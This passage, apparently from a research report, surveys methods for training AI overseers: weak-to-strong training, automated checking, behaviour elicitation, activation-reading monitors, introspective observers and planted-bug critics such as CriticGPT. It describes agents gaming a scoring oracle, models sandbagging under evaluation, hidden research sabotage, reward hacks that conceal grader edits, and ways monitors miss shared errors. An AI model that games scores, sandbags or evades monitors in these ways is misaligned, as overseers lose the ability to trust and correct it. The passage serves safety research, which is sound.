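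The code reviews and bug reports counted earlier might give monitors a similar head start. But the deceptive answers in these tests were mostly a paragraph or a page long, and no agent had spent hours making them look honest.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A model can become better than its labellers because their mistakes can cancel out. Suppose eleven labellers judge the same case, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

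$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92$$

Now suppose one case in five is a trap that fools most people in the same way. Each labeller is right on only 20% of the traps and on 82.5% of the other cases, which still averages to 70%.

| Labellers per case | Majority is right, no traps | Majority is right, one case in five a trap | Majority is right on the traps |
|---|---|---|---|
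| 1 | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 10% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 1% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% | Almost never |

When the data contains traps, more labels stop improving accuracy once it reaches 80%. They lower accuracy on the traps themselves, because a single labeller occasionally gets a trap right but a majority vote of many labellers almost never does.

Developers rarely buy eleven labels per case, but training can have a similar effect. A model trains on many similar cases labelled by different people, and if it can't predict which labeller will make a mistake on which case, its best prediction is the label most people would give. Aouad and colleagues tested this by adding random noise that changed 33.6% of their labels. The improvement with more comparisons followed almost the same curve, although the fit was slightly looser.

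The Anthropic reward models show both effects on one set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, got 86% right, while people averaged 75% according to a later study that Bai and colleagues cite. But on three comparisons it preferred the wrong answer with high confidence, each time choosing a polished answer with subtle errors over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer explained US presidential elections but put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538).

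The crowdworkers probably had the same blind spot. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The researchers say another possible explanation is that people wrote the misleading answers, so the answers looked unlike anything in the training data.

Comparing labellers with each other can't reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai (2026) give a short proof in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Each labeller's answer is the truth plus that labeller's error. If the truth were higher by some amount and every error lower by the same amount, the answers would not change. We therefore can't tell the two situations apart, however many answers we collect, and finding the shared error requires at least some labels from a more reliable source.

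### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Cancelling errors is only one way for a model to surpass its labellers. It may also know things that they don't, in which case the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by having a small model play the part of the human labellers:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task.
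2. They had the teacher label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling.

They summarised each experiment as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

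If the teacher scores 70%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every experiment, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker and almost nothing when it was much weaker. On predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses, the task closest to an overseer's work, they usually recovered only about 10%. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), who co-wrote the study, took the preference result as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't be enough for models much more capable than people.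 But he added that people could still usually tell good chatbot responses from bad ones, and that they may not make the same kinds of errors as small models.

The students often agreed with their teachers on more examples than the teachers had labelled correctly, so they must also have copied some mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. With unlimited labels from the same teacher, a student that only fits those labels should become a perfect copy of the teacher, with a PGR of zero. More labels can therefore make a student worse if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern.

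Burns and colleagues got better results by changing the training objective to also reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The change helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the two models were close in ability. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later tested several modifications, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

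These experiments probably overstate how far a model can surpass human labellers, for two reasons. First, GPT-4's training would have taught it little about how GPT-2 goes wrong, whereas future models will be trained on an enormous amount of text about how people judge things, so they may copy human mistakes more easily. Second, GPT-4's training text included examples of people doing similar tasks well, but no text shows anyone auditing at a superhuman level.

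### What later work added

Later research mostly explains when a student model outperforms its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes this to complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60% can learn from a teacher at 70% and finish at 75% if the two models know different things. This is a reason not to use a close relative of the overseen model as its teacher or judge, since the two are likely to have similar gaps in knowledge.

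*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that earlier theory predicts a student will improve on its teacher if the student has more capacity, if its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or if training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simple kind of network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, in which case halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter.

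In these theories, the kind of error matters more than the amount. A student inherits mistakes that it can easily represent as a pattern and filters out many of the others. In an example from Li and Cai, the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the labellers' largest mistakes form a pattern that the student can learn. Choosing the most accurate labellers can therefore be the wrong policy if their few mistakes form such a pattern.

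Another approach is to discard bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher model's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. Each student then teaches a stronger one, and the gains accumulate along the chain. Human labellers' internal activity can't be read this way, so a version for them would need another signal, such as their stated confidence.

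In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had set AI agents to work on the problem. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

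One of their methods, which scored 0.78, shows how such a gain is possible. It estimated when the teacher's labels were unreliable, and in those cases relied more on the student's own preferences from before training. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the process.

The 0.97 should be treated with caution, though, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they got back a score computed from the correct labels. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. A team trying to surpass human labellers on a new oversight task wouldn't have such a score, because nobody would have the correct labels.

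Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on mathematics and coding data. The best one worked on both, while another, which depended heavily on the student's initial guesses, worked on mathematics but failed on code. When they applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Its initial preferences on that data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, so a better attempt might still work.

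### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

People can often label easy cases reliably even when they get hard ones wrong. A monitor might learn from transcripts in which the cheating is obvious and then be used on subtle ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. The model avoids copying labellers' mistakes because the labels are mostly right, but it has to extend the rule to hard cases by itself.

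*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. Some found that training on easy examples works almost as well on hard tests as training on hard examples. Others found that hard examples work better, and in one study easy examples added very little.

A translation experiment in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) kept the amount of data fixed and changed only the share of hard examples. Accuracy on specialist terms was 78.7% when none of the examples were hard and 89.9% when all of them were. Making just a quarter of them hard achieved 71% of that improvement. But in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models that learned mathematics from only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than those that learned from a varied mix.

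If oversight works similarly, experts should label a moderate number of hard transcripts while cheaper labellers or programs do the rest. A quarter of a training set the size of MALT's reviewed portion would be fewer than 700 transcripts, which is affordable, but labelling them correctly is difficult.

Overseers also face conditions that easy-to-hard methods handle badly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested such methods, and others that use no human labels, on data designed to challenge them. All of the methods did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to the truth, and some did worse when one answer was much more common than the other. Agent transcripts have both problems, because an agent's confident summary of its own work is prominent and may be false, and honest sessions vastly outnumber dishonest ones.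 Without correct labels for the hard cases, people might not notice that the method had failed.

### Which mistakes an overseer will inherit

An overseer should surpass its labellers when their mistakes are scattered and it has already learned the concept they are trying to judge. For example, a tired reviewer might miss a commented-out assertion on page 40 of a transcript. That mistake is scattered because another reviewer would probably catch it, and the next transcript will have its assertion somewhere else. The professional testers who labelled hacking agents' actions for *ScopeJudge* were unanimous on most of them, and many of their disagreements were probably similar lapses. A model trained on their majority verdicts could plausibly become more reliable than any one tester.

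To surpass its labellers, a model must also understand the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws out a model's knowledge without human labels. The method did no better than random guessing when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because nothing the model knew about poetry pointed to that rule. Models already know what cheating on a test looks like, but they can't guess one company's rules about which files an agent may delete, so someone has to supply those rules in labels or instructions.

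An overseer will copy its labellers' mistakes when they tend to make the same mistake, it follows a simple pattern, and there are many labels to learn it from. Well-hidden sabotage meets the first two conditions because it resembles honest work. The reviewers in the study by Shenoy and colleagues fully identified only 17% of the sabotage they encountered. If eleven such reviewers voted independently on each record and every case were equally hard, the majority would identify about 0.5% of the sabotage. A monitor trained on those majority verdicts would learn to judge nearly all sabotaged research as honest.

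The same reviewers could provide more useful labels if developers asked them which of two records was sabotaged. Going by their AUROC, they would answer correctly 59% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a majority of eleven such comparisons would be right 73% of the time, about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 did on its own. But at 90 minutes per record, each majority label would take 33 hours of skilled work, and the improvement would shrink if a clever sabotage fooled most of the reviewers.

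Correct answers from another source would help much more than further votes, and an overseer may not need many. In Li and Cai's simplified setting, the number of correct labels needed to decide how far to trust each labeller depends on the number of labellers and how much their answers leave unresolved, not on the size of the student. For sabotage, the obvious source of correct answers is whoever committed it. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code, partly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose.

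## Oversight tasks whose answers can be checked automatically

People spent time on each bug they planted for CriticGPT. For some oversight tasks, though, a program or another model can check the overseer's answer, so developers can produce as many training examples as their computing power allows. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argued in January 2026 that most oversight tasks can be checked this way. If he is right, the second premise of the scarcity argument, that oversight data are scarce, is false.

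### Hard to find, easy to check

Steinhardt accepts the first premise, so he thinks specialised overseers can outperform general AI only if they have plenty of their own data.

Steinhardt expects oversight tasks to have answers that can be checked automatically, because many findings are hard to discover but easy to verify. Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding assistant ever inserts malware into a user's code. Finding a request that triggers this might take a million attempts, but anyone who has the request can send it again and read the code. Steinhardt calls such tasks self-verifiable. He includes many claims about causes, since a researcher who suspects that a phrase in the prompt makes a model lie can remove the phrase and see whether the lying stops.

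AI models also produce the data for these tasks. By Steinhardt's figures, a single collection of agent transcripts can contain 400 million tokens, and an overseer could learn to explain the internal activity that each text produces in a model.

The argument works best for questions about what a model could do, because one good example is enough to prove that it could. A negative answer is much harder to verify, since a million failed attempts to get the coding assistant to insert malware don't prove that it never does. The same problem applies to monitors. If a monitor flags command 14 as cheating, someone can check that command, but if it finds no cheating, someone has to read the whole transcript to confirm that.

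### Training a model to find prompts that trigger bad behaviour

Behaviour elicitation is the search for inputs that make a model behave in a certain way. An investigator model writes a prompt, the overseen model responds, and a judge model scores how well the response matches a description of the behaviour. The score becomes the investigator's reward.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues first trained a model to work backwards from a response to a prompt that could have produced it. They then used reinforcement learning to favour prompts that made the target behaviour more likely. Finally, they steered each round of training towards prompts that earlier rounds had missed. The resulting investigators elicited every harmful behaviour in a standard test called AdvBench, and got models to state falsehoods 85% of the time.

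Rare behaviours make this kind of training difficult, because an investigator that never succeeds never gets a reward. Schwettmann describes Transluce's solution, the propensity bound. A separate proposal model writes the bad response, and the investigator's reward depends partly on how likely the overseen model was to write the same thing. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is the average of

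$$\log p(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x) + \lambda\,J(x,y)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the overseen model gives this response, $q$ is the probability that the proposal model gives it, $J$ is the judge's score, and $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's score counts.

Suppose the proposal model always writes one particular harmful response, so $\log q$ is zero, and the judge gives it full marks. If the overseen model would write that response once in a million attempts, $\log p$ is −13.8. A better prompt that increases the chance to one in 10,000 raises $\log p$ to −9.2. The investigator can therefore tell that the new prompt is better, even though 100 ordinary samples from it would have a 99% chance of not including the response.

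Automated search has already produced a lot of data. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used it to find more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The catalogue has over 175,000 annotated transcripts, about 65 times the number that people reviewed for MALT. But each behaviour is a response to a single message, so a monitor can't learn much from the catalogue about agents that cheat at some point during hours of work.

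Searching also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers a behaviour, and the judge wrongly accepts one harmless response in a thousand. A search through a million prompts would find about one real case and 1,000 false ones, and reinforcement learning would then train the investigator to find more of the false ones. Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem when their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They report that automated searches often exploit such errors.

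The team used human labels to correct its judges. People reviewed transcripts that the search had found, and when they disagreed with a judge, an AI agent rewrote the judge's instructions. The team repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human ones. Elicitation therefore still needs human judgement, but after a few rounds of review for each behaviour, a judge can label thousands of transcripts.

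Automated search may already beat people at one oversight task, finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic's goal was for automated search to do this at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met this goal in October 2026, in a comparison with bounties on the company's biological weapons safeguards. This is good evidence that automated systems aren't limited to human performance when success is easy to check. It is weaker evidence for specialised training, because a strong general model with good instructions might have done as well.

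### Describing what makes a neuron fire

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that computes a number for each token. When the number is high, the neuron "fires". One neuron might fire on the names of rivers, for example, and another on the ends of legal sentences. Models can learn to write such descriptions without any human examples:

1. An explainer model looks at texts on which a neuron fired strongly and proposes several descriptions.
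2. A second model, the simulator, reads a description and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's recorded activity, and a closer match gives the description a higher score.
4. Developers train the explainer on the descriptions with the highest scores.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter explainer this way and used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. It also outperformed GPT-4, which Steinhardt thinks is probably about ten times larger. He takes this as direct evidence that oversight can improve separately from general capability.

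The explainer doesn't need human labels for what each neuron does, so it can't copy labellers' mistakes. There are also plenty of neurons to explain. Llama 3.1 70B has 2.3 million, nearly eight times the number of tasks in *Big-Math* and *SWE-smith* combined.

When a reader asked Steinhardt whether the explainer might be gaming its score, he replied that the score depends on real neuron activity, not on a model's rating. But he conceded that an explainer could raise its score by tailoring its descriptions to the simulator, and that this was probably happening. His team spot-checked descriptions by hand, and those with higher scores seemed better.

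More varied tests make gaming harder, because a description that only suits one simulator is less likely to pass them all. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the descriptions, then tested them in several ways, including simulation and the creation of new inputs.

Still, answering an overseer's question takes much more than describing neurons. Steinhardt's colleagues used their neuron descriptions to investigate why many models treat 9.11 as larger than 9.8, which is useful but much simpler than working out whether a model is sabotaging research.

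### Turning experiments into a trillion tokens

In July 2026, Transluce published a plan to produce data for far more kinds of oversight question. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, describes an assistant that would take a question in ordinary language, turn it into an experiment written in Python, and suggest inputs for which the experiment should give a positive result. A person could then run the code to check. His main example asks when a model sandbags:

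1. The program starts with a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit it.
2. The overseen model attempts each task twice, once with a line announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
3. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program subtracts the average score with the announcement from the average score without it.
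5. It prints whether the difference is greater than 1.5, then prints the description of the tasks.

The program has the description from the start but prints it last, and this order makes the record useful for training. A language model trained on the record has to predict, from the code and the word "True", which kind of task made the overseen model do worse when told it was in an evaluation. A model that becomes good at this can answer the original question by continuing the text.

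Steinhardt hypothesizes that every well-defined oversight question can be turned into a task whose answers can be checked automatically. To test for hidden goals, a program could record whether most of a model's replies advance some goal and whether the model denies having that goal when asked. Other programs would change a model's internal activity or fine-tune the model on new data, then measure the effects.

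Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* also explains where the programs would come from. An AI assistant would read papers on the science of machine learning and write programs inspired by their experiments. Steinhardt estimates that there are at least 10,000 such papers, with about ten usable experiments in each. That gives 100,000 programs, and Transluce would run each on about 10,000 inputs:

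$$100{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 1\text{ billion records}$$

At roughly 1,000 tokens per record, the result is a trillion tokens, slightly more than all the public code in *The Stack v2*. Steinhardt says developers use about that many tokens to pretrain models with tens of billions of parameters.

Steinhardt says the training data can never be "wrong", because each record would show what the program actually printed, even if the assistant misunderstood a paper.

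Producing the data would still take a lot of compute. One run of the sandbagging program needs 40 answers from the overseen model and 40 scores from the judge, so a billion runs like it would need 40 billion of each. The records would also cover only 100,000 different experiments, all inspired by existing papers, no matter how many inputs Transluce used.

Transluce therefore plans to start small:

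| Stage | Records | Model size (parameters) | What Transluce hopes to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | About 10,000 | 1 to 8 billion | Steady progress on easy tasks, then on harder ones |
| About 100 tasks together | About 100,000 | 8 to 30 billion | Training on many tasks improves results on each one |
| Broad training | 1 to 10 million | 30 to 100 billion | Good results without further training for a particular task |

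Even the largest of these runs would use only 1% of the planned billion records.

Two more stages would add reinforcement learning, because a model that suggests plausible inputs will rarely find one that triggers a rare behaviour. The model would reason, submit suggestions, see their scores and try again. In a hypothetical example, it looks for prompts that make the overseen model switch languages without being asked. Its first prompt requests an answer in two languages and scores badly, because the overseen model is only following instructions. A question about a Spanish saying scores better, because the overseen model switches to Spanish on its own.

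Towards the end, people would write their own questions and rate the assistant's programs, explanations and answers. Most of the data for teaching the assistant to talk to users would still be synthetic.

All of this was a plan, and Transluce warned that the details could change. Its *Research* page lists studies published since then on some of the component tasks, including finding prompts that produce an exact string and predicting the effects of fine-tuning. As of early November, the page listed no finished foundation model.

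Outside oversight, *MLE-World* (2026) uses a similar method on a much smaller scale. It trains a language model to predict the output of machine learning programs without running them, using records of real runs by five AI agents on 17 tasks. The records include failed runs, because a model trained only on successful ones is least accurate on faulty programs. For the same reason, an oversight model would need records of the many experiments that find nothing suspicious.

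### Learning from a model's internal activity

An overseer that reads only transcripts can miss whatever the overseen model doesn't write down. This is a growing problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's Anthropic team, which studies how models work internally, now gives more weight to monitors that read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

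An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In one of its training tasks, it gets the activations from a few consecutive tokens and has to predict the tokens before or after them. Any text will produce activations, and the text itself contains the correct answer, so there is almost no limit on this kind of data. The blog post *Activation Oracles*, which explains the method, puts the full training set at about a million examples.

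Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that activation oracles improve with more data and with more varied data. They also worked on tasks unlike the ones they were trained on, such as finding a secret word that another model would hint at but never say. But they can make up plausible answers, as critics have noted in posts such as *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. *Building better activation oracles* describes an improved training method but calls the gains in capability marginal.

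In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true. A false statement could persist if it helped the second model, just as a neuron description can score well by suiting its simulator. The descriptions still became more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

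The strongest recent result comes from training a model to answer questions about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the assistant that talks to users, but has a separate role and isn't rewarded for pleasing them.

The observer's training data come from the assistant's own behaviour. In some examples, the assistant answers a prompt five times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 turns the results into questions and answers. The observer sees only the prompt and must predict how the assistant will respond. In others, the researchers secretly tell the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer must infer the trait from the response. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the observer predicts how the assistant's behaviour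 would change if someone edited the prompt, and the researchers compare its predicted probability with how often the behaviour occurs in real samples.

The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour outside its training, such as flattering users, lying under pressure and reward hacking:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
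| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

This supports Steinhardt's argument, since automatically produced examples improved detection of kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in them. Accuracy also rose steadily with the amount of data. At first, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about the same amount, so each extra example still helped less than the one before, but producing more examples here takes only computing power.

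The last row suggests that sharing weights with the assistant gives the observer an advantage. But the comparison may exaggerate this advantage, because this training may have harmed both outside models. They did much worse than an outside model without it.

The observer's results also have clear limits. They come from one model, and the reward hacking test had only 40 cases. When the observer and an outside model, GLM-5.3, both reasoned before answering, their AUROCs were almost identical (0.823 for the observer). The researchers didn't test the observer on models given hidden objectives through further training, which a later section covers.

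Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Correct records of flawed experiments

A program's output correctly records what happened when it ran, but the experiment may still be a poor test of the behaviour it was meant to measure.

The sandbagging program contains a small example. Its judge rates answers from 0 to 10, but according to a note in Transluce's plan, all judges return a score between 0 and 1. If so, the difference could never exceed 1.5, and the program would print "False" for every model, including one that always sandbags. The code is illustrative and the mistake is easy to fix, but all of those records would be accurate, so no one could find the mistake from the data.

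Other problems are harder to fix. The program measures a difference in scores, but not whether the model caused it deliberately. Announcing a safety evaluation might make an honest model more cautious, and the judge might then rate its answers as less skilful. A model that does sandbag could also recognise Claude's tasks as a test without being told. It would then do badly with or without the announcement, and the program would measure no difference.

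Chance will produce some positive results too. Suppose a model never sandbags, but its two scores on the same task differ randomly, with a standard deviation of three points. The average difference over 20 tasks would still exceed 1.5 points about 1.3% of the time, or in roughly 130 of 10,000 runs. If real sandbagging is rarer than that, most of the records marked "True" will be false positives. It is easy to repeat the test on new tasks after a positive result, and a second run would eliminate nearly all of these errors.

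Repeating the experiment doesn't correct for a biased judge. If Qwen3-32B underrates cautious answers, it will do so in every record, and an overseer trained on a billion of those records will learn the same bias. Labellers who share a mistake cause the same problem, but here a single labeller would judge an enormous number of cases. The plan would use several judge models for some tasks, which helps only if they make different mistakes.

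The choice of inputs also affects what the overseer learns. If the program prints "True", the probability that a given kind of task was responsible is

$$P(\text{task}\mid\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{True}\mid\text{task})\,P(\text{task})}{P(\text{True})}$$

where $P(\text{task})$ is simply how often that kind of task appeared among the inputs. Suppose a model underperforms on 20% of chemistry inputs and 1% of coding inputs. If chemistry makes up 10% of the inputs and coding the rest, then 69% of the positive results come from chemistry. If chemistry makes up only 1%, that falls to 17%, and an overseer asked where the model sandbags will usually say coding. Every record is correct in both cases. Steinhardt recognises this problem and says the choice of inputs needs more care than the choice of programs, where more is always better.

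Like Transluce's work, *PyINE*, by St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero, uses programs as a source of correct answers. It runs Python programs and uses the records to label tasks, then builds models with controlled gaps in their behaviour to test overseers. Because the researchers create the gaps, they know what the overseer should find. They would not have known answers to check against if the overseer were searching an ordinary model for misbehaviour.

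### Subtle misbehaviour and uncooperative models

A reader raised two main objections to Steinhardt's essay. The first was that some misbehaviour is hard to verify even after someone has found it. For example, a sophisticated reward hack might fool expert programmers, and it may be hard to tell whether a model is holding back on safety research.

Steinhardt replied that complicated behaviours should break down into simpler ones that people or programs can verify. An overseer that understood the simpler behaviours and how they fit together could then recognise the complicated one. This seems plausible for many reward hacks. For example, if an agent edits a grader and then conceals the edit, both actions leave evidence.

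Automatic checking is hardest for tasks without clear criteria, such as detecting research sabotage, where each decision can be defensible and only the pattern is suspicious. A researcher might choose a small sample, a weak baseline and an unusual measure, each for a respectable reason. The sandbagging program doesn't solve this, because it needs a judge that can tell good research from slightly worse research.

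The second objection was that a model rewarded for satisfying an overseer may learn to deceive it, even if the overseer is superhuman at grading. Developers could avoid this by using the overseer only for audits, but then it could no longer help train better behaviour directly.

Steinhardt agreed with most of this, but questioned whether rewarding and penalising behaviour is the best way to align models in the long run. He would prefer to trace bad behaviour back to the training data that caused it. If an overseen model schemed, he hoped a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch it. He was less worried about the overseers, because they can be much smaller than the most capable models and so should be less likely to develop strange behaviour.

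The 8-billion-parameter neuron explainer fits that description, but the observer doesn't. The observer shares its weights with the assistant it watches, so training that corrupted the assistant could corrupt the observer too. Training the observer clearly changed the assistant as well, because asking the assistant directly about its behaviour became much more reliable, with the AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892.

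That was a welcome side effect, but *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. A developer who follows this advice can still use the observer to find misbehaviour, but will need another way to correct it.

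## Planted errors and staged misbehaviour as training data

Whoever plants a fault knows where it is, so an overseer can learn from faults that most reviewers would miss. However, planted faults may differ from those models produce on their own, and an overseer trained on them may become good only at finding planted faults.

### How to stage an example

The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Start with a task and a good result, such as a working program or an honest agent's transcript.
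2. Edit a fault into the result, or have a model do the same task with instructions to misbehave.
3. Record what the fault is, and delete any instructions that would give it away.
4. Pair the faulty version with a harmless version of the same task.
5. Train a critic to describe the fault, or a monitor to tell the two versions apart.

The pairs stop the overseer from learning a shortcut. If every sabotaged transcript were about servers and every honest one about spreadsheets, the overseer could score perfectly by flagging every transcript about servers.

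METR made most of the misbehaviour in MALT by giving instructions to agents working on real computers, which is expensive at scale. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) had models invent the transcripts instead. In their first method, STRIDE, one model writes an entire transcript, including the output of commands that never ran. A second model rates how realistic it looks, and the first tries again. In the second, Gloom, one model plays an agent with a secret goal and another plays the computer. Each method produced 1,000 transcripts, half of them harmless.

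Models don't always misbehave convincingly when told to, so developers have to filter the results. If the filter reads transcripts the way a monitor does, it will throw out any sabotage too subtle for it to detect, leaving only examples that are easy to catch. Storf and colleagues therefore gave their filter the agent's secret plan, so it only had to check whether the agent had carried it out.

Models that write transcripts also tend to repeat themselves. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote examples to train detectors to recognise when another model was faking. The researchers rejected any example that shared too many phrases with a real response or another synthetic one. The intended labels were reliable, matching an AI judge's verdicts on 1,284 of 1,287 examples.

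### CriticGPT

OpenAI tried this approach on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reads a question and a program and comments on particular passages.

OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, they wrote an explanation as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

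The same contractors then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from their own explanations. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. In the final version, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose among them using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage the critique commented on.

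The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a planted bug to check against. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did far worse in automated tests, even on naturally occurring bugs.

The text lengths reported in the paper imply that the training data contained only about 7,300 human-written critiques, presumably the contractors' explanations.

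OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the same pool, who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors could run the code and look things up, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, and then to not knowing particular software libraries well enough. They thought some people could surely beat the models, so CriticGPT was better than typical paid reviewers but not necessarily better than experts.

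ChatGPT also caught more planted bugs than the contractors, without special training as a critic. CriticGPT did even better, and the researchers roughly estimated that an ordinary model would need 30 times as much pretraining compute to match it. This is good evidence that training on a few thousand planted faults can improve an overseer faster than general progress would.

CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing faults. In one example, at least one of its several warnings about a short encryption program described a bug that didn't exist. It invented bugs and raised trivial issues much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors could edit CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT produced by itself.

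The planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot, partly because someone had already caught the natural bugs in the comparison. Before OpenAI added the search procedure, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Even so, it was more accurate and more complete on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

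Some of the skill carried over to tasks other than code. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which were not about programming. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When people re-rated answers that had been rated flawless without seeing a critique, they marked only 6% down by that much. But an early critic did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a hard competition problem.

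### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

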